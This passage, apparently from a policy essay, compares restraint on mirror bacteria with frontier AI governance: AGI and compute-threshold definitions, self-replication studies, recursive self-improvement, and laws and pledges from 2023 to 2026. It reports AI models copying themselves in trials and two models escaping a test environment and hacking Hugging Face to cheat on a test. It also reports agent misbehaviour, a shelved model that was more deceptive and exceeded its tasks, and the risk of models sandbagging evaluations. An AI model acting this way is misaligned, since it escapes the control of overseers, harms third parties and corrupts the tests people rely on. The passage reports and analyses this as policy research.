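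Three cases are too few to show which of the five differences mattered most, especially as the first two cases share several of them. Still, some look more important than others.

Who gave the warning probably mattered a great deal. Adamala and some of her co-authors gave up their own project, and they were respected in the field that would have to stop. Drexler was an outsider to chemistry who kept promoting the technology he warned about, and Smalley, the best-known chemist in the argument, said it was impossible. Scientists who knew little about assemblers had good reason to believe Smalley, whereas those who know little about mirror bacteria have to weigh a few dissenters against 38 colleagues, several of whom had wanted to make the bacteria.

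Mirror life also requires a change to the argument that nobody can regulate a technology before it exists. Lewis expected serious discussion to wait until a technology looked close. Mirror life may be 30 years away, yet funders have already refused to pay for it. But chemists have made large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, and immunologists can test how cells and animals respond to such molecules. In 2006 nobody could do anything comparable with a piece of an assembler. People seem willing to act before a dangerous technology exists, as long as enough of its parts can already be made and studied.

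A narrow definition helped but was not sufficient. Charo warned the workshop that some early bans on human cloning had covered laboratory work that worried nobody, because legislators had defined cloning badly. Adamala and colleagues avoided this problem by separating mirror molecules from mirror organisms, which gave drug researchers less reason to oppose their proposal. The Foresight Guidelines also had a narrow definition, but it had little effect because no funder adopted it.

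Hardly anyone expects to make money from mirror bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. This contrast weakens Reynolds's argument that a ban must be perfect because a cheat could dominate everyone else. Someone who broke a ban on mirror life would gain little and endanger their own country as well as others. But the ban would need to be stricter in another respect, because a single release might be impossible to undo.

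Enforcement is the weakest part of the arrangement. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might make mirror bacteria feasible in less than ten years. At that price, a refusal by the large funders is a serious obstacle. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London wants academic publishers to refuse such work too, since a scientist who can neither get a grant nor publish the results has little reason to continue. But the cost will fall as chemists get better at making mirror molecules, and a rich company or a military programme needs neither a public grant nor a journal. Lentzos also recalls that when the NIH in 2017 lifted a three-year halt on some experiments with dangerous viruses, papers appeared so quickly that work seemed to have continued during the halt.

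The restraint on mirror life is therefore mostly soft law, made up of a scientific warning, conference statements, advice from international bodies and promises by some funders to withhold money. Those promises make it stronger than any restraint on molecular nanotechnology. A binding ban has been under discussion for only two years, too short a time to call it stalled. However, nobody has yet had to keep to the agreement when close to making a mirror cell. The scientists who gave up mirror cells did so when the cells were at least ten years away. Zhu's ribosome may be an earlier test, because his laboratory is trying to build it and its critics have not agreed on whether he should stop.

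## Whether AI law can define what it regulates

Scientists who oppose mirror bacteria can define them exactly, but people who write rules for artificial intelligence can seldom be so precise, because engineers disagree about the main terms. This disagreement need not prevent a law, since governments regulated nanomaterials despite years of argument over how to define them. So far, arguments about definitions in AI have affected who must obey a rule more than whether a rule exists.

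### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. It says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That leaves much to the judgment of OpenAI, which would lose by stopping.

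The definition of AGI became financially important when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it, so OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one. According to press reports in December 2024, the two companies had agreed to tie the decision to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could apply that test, but a highly capable system that OpenAI kept for its own research would fail it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI, but they did not settle what criteria the panel should use.

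The same month, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues tried to make the idea measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a theory that psychologists apply to human intelligence tests, they divided cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and several kinds of memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

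Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent while forgetting each day's work, which would disqualify it from most jobs. The Foresight Institute's scorecards had the same flaw. The total is also a poor measure of danger, because a model could be expert at hacking and score badly on hearing and vision.

A company raising money gains from a loose definition of AGI that it is about to meet, but it would gain from a strict one if a law imposed duties on AGI. Legislators in the EU, California and New York left AGI out of the tests in their laws, so the dispute over its definition has not blocked any of them. Definitions would matter more for the bill described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually defined as AI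 that far surpasses human abilities. A court would need to know when a developer had built such a system, and could not tell from how much the system earned.

### Frontier models and the counting of operations

Legislators have mostly defined advanced AI by the amount of arithmetic that goes into making it. A developer trains a language model by feeding it text in fragments called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out the adjustment. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly

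C ≈ 6ND

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In 2025 the European Commission added a guide figure of 10²³ operations used in training. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which regulators presume if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

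California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

New York's legislature also chose 10²⁶ operations when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but added a requirement that the computing for training cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. When the governor signed the bill that December, she and the legislators agreed to replace the spending requirement with California's revenue test.

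Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, shows how much the choice of number matters. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and little more than a third of California's. The model therefore does not count as a frontier model in California, so it makes no difference that Meta's revenue is hundreds of times the state's minimum. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold with a model of the same size.

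The table also includes a hypothetical start-up with $50 million in revenue and a real model, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Model | Operations in training | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Frontier model in California | Heaviest Californian duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
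| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| The start-up's model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |

The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance. It may also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing, even if its model is among the most powerful in the world. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress in July 2026, would also vary its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A lower computation threshold, such as the EU's, gives regulators information about more models and covers more companies that would prefer to be exempt.

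The dispute over thresholds came closest to blocking a rule in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill partly because it singled out large, expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so he evidently did not think this flaw ruled out every law with such a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at his request between the two decisions, favoured training computation over other measures of the resources used to develop a model, but recommended combining it with other tests.

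### How thresholds weaken

Developers keep learning to do more with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs C₀ operations today will need

C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. The requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months. A developer could then match a model that had just crossed California's line while staying around the EU's.

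An early example was R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was built on DeepSeek-V3 and rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. The additional training took little computation compared with V3's original run, so R1, like V3, stayed well below 10²⁵ operations.

Computation at run time is harder to regulate under these laws because it happens after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, describes how models can solve harder problems by working through many intermediate steps before they answer. The largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ for a 1,000-token answer. If the model instead writes 100 solutions of 10,000 tokens each and a program picks the best, it uses a thousand times as much computation. This may produce a much better answer,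 but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

Run-time computation matters for predicting what a model can do as well as for classifying it. A regulator who tests a model with a small budget for each question may underestimate what it could do for a user who can spend much more. Adding run-time computation to the total that the law counts would create a different problem, because a popular model could cross the line by answering millions of simple questions. The largest Llama 3.1 model would use as much computation as its training did after producing about 47 trillion tokens.

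### AI systems that copy themselves

In March 2024 senior scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This included building a new system of similar or greater ability. The scientists therefore put self-replication and self-improvement under one rule, although a machine might be capable of only one.

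That December, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave two models ten trials each and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy of the model was running at the end without human help. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 succeeded five times, and Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded nine times. In a larger study in 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded.

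Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but even one success shows that copying was possible under those conditions. People disagree about what that proves, since the trials took place on the researchers' own equipment, with their approval, and did not show that a model could get out of a company's data centre or survive attempts to shut it down. Self-copying software is also not new, as computer worms have spread from machine to machine since the 1980s.

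Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, acquiring a copy of a model, running it elsewhere and keeping it running. It tests these abilities separately and does not require a model to do everything in sequence. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When only the hardest tasks counted, this was true of 9 groups.

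That is a generous test. A system that succeeds in just 7 per cent of single attempts would pass it, because

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

If a complete escape took four stages, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The component tests could still give warning by revealing progress before any system managed the whole sequence. By the end of 2025, the Institute had reported that success rates in its tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent.

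The Foresight Guidelines' test of machinery and instructions would give a third answer. An AI model's files are closer to instructions alone, because the model cannot make the chips it runs on. In principle this dependence is a useful safeguard, like an assembler's need for a synthetic vitamin. But cutting off the supply of computers would be much harder, because suitable ones can be rented in many countries.

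A broad definition suits people who want urgent action, because they can say that models already meet it, while developers benefit from one that requires a complete escape. The dispute has not visibly blocked a rule. The AI Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks, but no duty in the Act depends on a definition of copying. Legislators relied on the computation threshold instead, and both models in the first Fudan study fall below it. From published training figures, the 6ND formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for Llama and 8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen.

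### AI that builds better AI

The idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that smarter-than-human machines would produce an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Good and describes a current disagreement. Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using better tools.

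An AI model can contribute to its own development while people still run the project. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* recounts that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped OpenAI improve the model's training and support the release of later versions. OpenAI's engineers were still running the project.

California's proposal of November 2026 would give the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) defines RSI as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input", so a model that still needs human input would not count. The announcement also uses a broader phrase, AI that can develop more powerful versions of itself, without mentioning human input. Officials would have to choose between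 the two wordings, because a cap suggests that self-improvement comes in degrees, while a system either needs human input or does not.

Suppose AI does 95 per cent of a laboratory's research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. If nothing else holds up the work, a year of research takes about 18 days. Experiments would also have to wait for computers, so the gain would be smaller. But even at a fraction of that speed, officials might have little time to react, although people would still be doing some of the research.

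The federal SAFE AI Act takes a different approach, which may let a regulator act without first deciding what counts as RSI. Its sponsors released an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) in November, followed by a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, limit either the growth of a model's capabilities or the "inputs" to its development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

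Other definitions differ in how much the machine must do alone:

| Definition or test | Does it cover the laboratory where AI does 95 per cent of the research? |
|---|---|
| California: a model designs its successor without human input | No |
| Anthropic: a system can fully build its own successor | No |
| SAFE draft: limits on capability growth or inputs | Yes, if the laboratory exceeds a limit that CAISI has set |
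| SAFE draft: meaningful human oversight | It depends on what CAISI requires of the people who remain |

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses its definition for "full" self-improvement. Others treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something that can already be partly present. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) discusses it as a speed-up in research, drawing on an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which measures AI capabilities. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reserves the term for the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor, and reports that the revised FRONTIER Act has a new category of catastrophic risk from RSI.

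The strict definition benefits developers, who might escape a cap by keeping one person in the process to approve the machines' work. Supporters of a slowdown benefit if the law counts every speed-up, but it could then cover a programmer who uses AI to correct a few lines of code. The SAFE draft avoids both extremes by giving officials discretion, which leaves companies unsure what they will have to do.

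No legislature had yet rejected these proposals because of their definitions, but the proposals were only weeks old. Other bills used different wording. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a plan to ban "self-improving AI" until federal safeguards exist, and KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a proposed temporary moratorium in similar terms. The wording of a temporary ban matters immediately, because companies need to know on the first day which work to stop.

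### When a rough measure is enough

Police can enforce a speed limit without settling what dangerous driving is. The limit catches some careful drivers and misses some reckless slow ones, but speed is easy to measure. A threshold for AI could work the same way if crossing it led to closer examination rather than an automatic ban.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler favour using the amount of computation that goes into training as a first filter, then testing what the selected models can do. Developers have to plan that amount before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until some version of it exists. Officials can compare the planned total with records of chips and electricity. More computation has also generally produced more capable models.

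Mistakes are tolerable when a threshold serves as a filter. A company whose harmless model exceeds it has to pay for some tests and paperwork, but that company could afford to train the model. Regulators can have another way to cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, such as the European Commission's power to designate smaller models. They can also change the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU's without a new Act, and SB 53 requires a state department to review California's definitions every year from 2027.

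Proxies could also help with recursive self-improvement (RSI). Officials could ask what share of research computing AI agents use without supervision, or how quickly new models improve on a fixed set of tests. Inspectors could begin collecting these figures before philosophers and engineers agree on what RSI is. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

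The history of nanotechnology gives this view some support, because the EU's 100-nanometre limit was useful to regulators even though it was arbitrary. If legislators had waited for a measure that tracked harm exactly, they would probably still have no limit.

### When the measure and the danger part company

Hooker replies in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A speed limit remains useful because the effect of a collision at a given speed changes slowly, but a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years from now may have very different abilities from one trained with the same number today.

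A developer can also avoid California's definition by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, with almost no loss of performance. It can then use more computation at run time, or better data. None of this requires bad faith, since making training cheaper is part of an engineer's job.

Revision helps only if officials do it promptly. The European Commission's review of its nanomaterial definition arrived 90 months after the promised date. If the computation needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a delay that long would reduce it by a factor of

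2^(90/8) ≈ 2,400

A threshold that was sensible at the start would by then miss nearly everything it was meant to cover. More frequent review, such as California's annual review, would avoid most of that error, but only if legislators act on the department's recommendations.

RSI makes the problem worse because an automated researcher would look for better training methods, among other things. If RSI cut the halving time from eight months to two, the computation needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in less than seven months. A limit on computation would therefore weaken fastest when the danger was growing fastest. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the related argument that rapid automated progress could leave governments unable to recognise new threats in time.

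A computation threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies to inspect, but a poor test of whether a system is safe. For recursive self-improvement, the SAFE draft's option of limiting capability growth is more promising than a fixed limit on inputs, since it would still apply if AI found ways to train its successors with less computation. CAISI would have to decide which capabilities to measure and how to weight them, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for AGI, and prevent companies from training their models to do badly on the tests.

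## Whether frontier AI governance has stalled: the record from 2023 to 2026

Governments have passed laws on frontier AI, whereas they passed none on assemblers and never adopted the proposed treaties and bans on molecular nanotechnology. But a law can change very little if it isn't enforced. By December 2026, some binding rules on frontier AI were in force, and the European Union had taken the first steps to enforce its own.

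### Europe's law, partly in force

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. It sorts uses of AI by risk and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The law applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The outright bans came first. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight practices that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring and scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases. A ninth ban, on systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

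Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) describes the new powers of the Commission's AI Office in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The office can demand documents, test a model, order the company to fix problems and have the model taken off the market. It can also impose fines, which for the largest companies can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

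Three weeks later the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the Office very cooperative during the first year but thinks it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. A request for information is the Office's mildest power, but a company that ignores one or answers it falsely can be fined.

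The Office is small for the job. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments, which have to enforce much of the rest of the Act, were behind schedule. According to 高, only eight of the 27 had given the Commission a contact for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The EU has also postponed a large part of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start applying in August 2026. Under an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The first date is 16 months later than planned, and the second is a year later. The Council of the EU's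 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 29 June, about five weeks before the first of the rules would have applied.

The Commission said the extra time would allow technical standards to be ready. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. She objects that the rules are too demanding, which a delay does not fix, and the delay also fails to satisfy people who want the protections sooner. The postponement matters less for frontier AI than it seems to, because it did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

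### California, New York and the attempt to override them

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law's first year originally published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. Legislators face something close to Collingridge's dilemma, and the law is supposed to ease it by making companies produce evidence that officials can check and use to write later rules.

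Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither SB 53 nor any other Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. He also thinks that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, which would undermine the evidence SB 53 is meant to collect. The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for one violation would be less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when its shares went on sale in November 2026. By contrast, a European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

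SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much tougher. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, pay for annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on several of the same ideas, including shutdown powers and mandatory audits.

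The result came out on 18 November. Besides the cap on recursive self-improvement, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists an emergency power to shut AI down, minimum safety standards and compulsory outside oversight. All of this needs legislation, and Newsom is about to leave office. Hashim and colleagues report that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028, or sooner with a two-thirds vote.

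New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it applies only from January 2027.

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and Moses counts California's among its targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a milder attempt the following June by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were still planning to override state laws, this time in return for federal powers over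 unsafe models.

By December the leading federal bills had dropped the idea. Hashim and colleagues compared three of them and found that none would displace a stronger state law, which they call a remarkable shift. The state laws have therefore survived so far, and court challenges are probably the more immediate threat to them.

### What the incidents of 2026 did to Congress

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. More disclosures followed, and by October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*.

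Legislators can't respond to incidents they haven't heard of, and companies had kept many of these to themselves for months. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The alarm at first made Washington more active. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a bill of their own. Solender (2026) treats this as an unusual case of agreement in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

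By 29 September, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators would introduce their bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a separate bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner. The Senate did pass two of his less contentious bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax authority.

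Then the Democrats won the elections by a wide margin. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that voters' dislike of unchecked AI contributed to the result, along with other issues, and expect the winners to disagree about what to do. Within a month, three serious federal proposals had appeared. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

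| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, limits on the pace of development, liability for what models do to third parties | Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model goes on release | A Democrat |
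| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A Democrat, after Obernolte, who co-led the first version, did not formally join the second |

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE draft is the strongest of the three, but they see a serious problem with its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. Some people worried about recursive self-improvement expect it as early as the summer of 2027.

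The incidents probably influenced legislators, since the proposals became much more specific and stronger within a few months. It is hard to establish how much of the change they caused, because in the same period METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, and an election had just shown politicians what voters thought. The EU's new powers had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face, because legislators had fixed their starting date two years earlier. The attack is more likely to have influenced Newsom's order, which came two months later and asked for wider incident reporting as well as shutdown powers. But by early December no American legislature had turned any of these proposals into a binding limit on frontier models.

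### Pledges, and one that became law

Companies started writing their own safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the protections the company will put in place before deploying a model that has them.

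In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Sixteen months later, SB 53 made publishing one compulsory for the largest developers. The Foresight Guidelines were written in the hope that they would also go from voluntary commitment to law. The companies had already accepted the practice, so SB 53 required little new of them, which helped the change happen quickly.

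A company that can rewrite its framework may still weaken it. In November 2026, critics including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". SB 53 would not prevent a company from weakening its framework, but it would make doing so quietly harder.

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments wanted to talk more about investment, and the United States and Britain did not sign the closing statement. Another summit followed in New Delhi in 2026. None of these meetings created an enforceable duty, but they led to some useful institutions, including government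 bodies that test models and the regular *International AI Safety Report*.

The most prominent pledge of 2026 is a White House document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies will adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. The document says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

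Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is sticking with self-regulation. Some signatories were already doing part of what they promised.

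The accord has since acquired some machinery. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It began work in October with a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December it agreed on the first dates with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

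| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Give a team of its own staff the job of watching over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

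These promises can be checked, which is an improvement on September, but nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish. It is also unclear who would count as a good auditor, so a company could meet its December deadline by hiring a lenient one. California has passed a law to accredit auditors, but the criteria are not due until May 2027, and a compulsory state register of AI auditors does not start until 2029.

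The accord may have slightly more legal force than its name implies. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman helps run the task force. The commission might therefore act against a company that announced an audit and never held one, though that would depend on the government's willingness to bring a case against firms whose success the President celebrates.

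### Diplomacy

Of everything in the AI record, international control looks most like the nanotechnology treaties. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose requirements on companies or countries. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence, and the dialogue lets every member state discuss AI governance. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

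The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, went further on paper when it opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI, but it does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more, since most frontier developers are in those two countries. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, but it does not slow AI development. Trump made clear that he had not wanted much cooperation, saying, "I didn't want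 to do anything, because we're leading."

Governments have not acted on calls for a halt. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major laboratory did. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a permanent ban, which Congress has not passed.

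### When companies held back

Two companies restrained themselves in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

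This decision had a commercial cost and kept a flawed model away from customers, but it did little to slow AI development. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would put off its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Earlier that month, when some employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals carried on, Amodei had rejected the idea.

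In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Part of the reason is presumably that Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

The estimate comes from a model of future research, so the exact number of days is not reliable. It also measures only one possible benefit. Six weeks of security work could be useful even if the dangerous model arrives at almost the same time, as long as the work succeeds. But the estimate does suggest that a single company can't give the world much more time by pausing one activity. Either company could also end its restraint at any time.

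### Deadlocked or moving?

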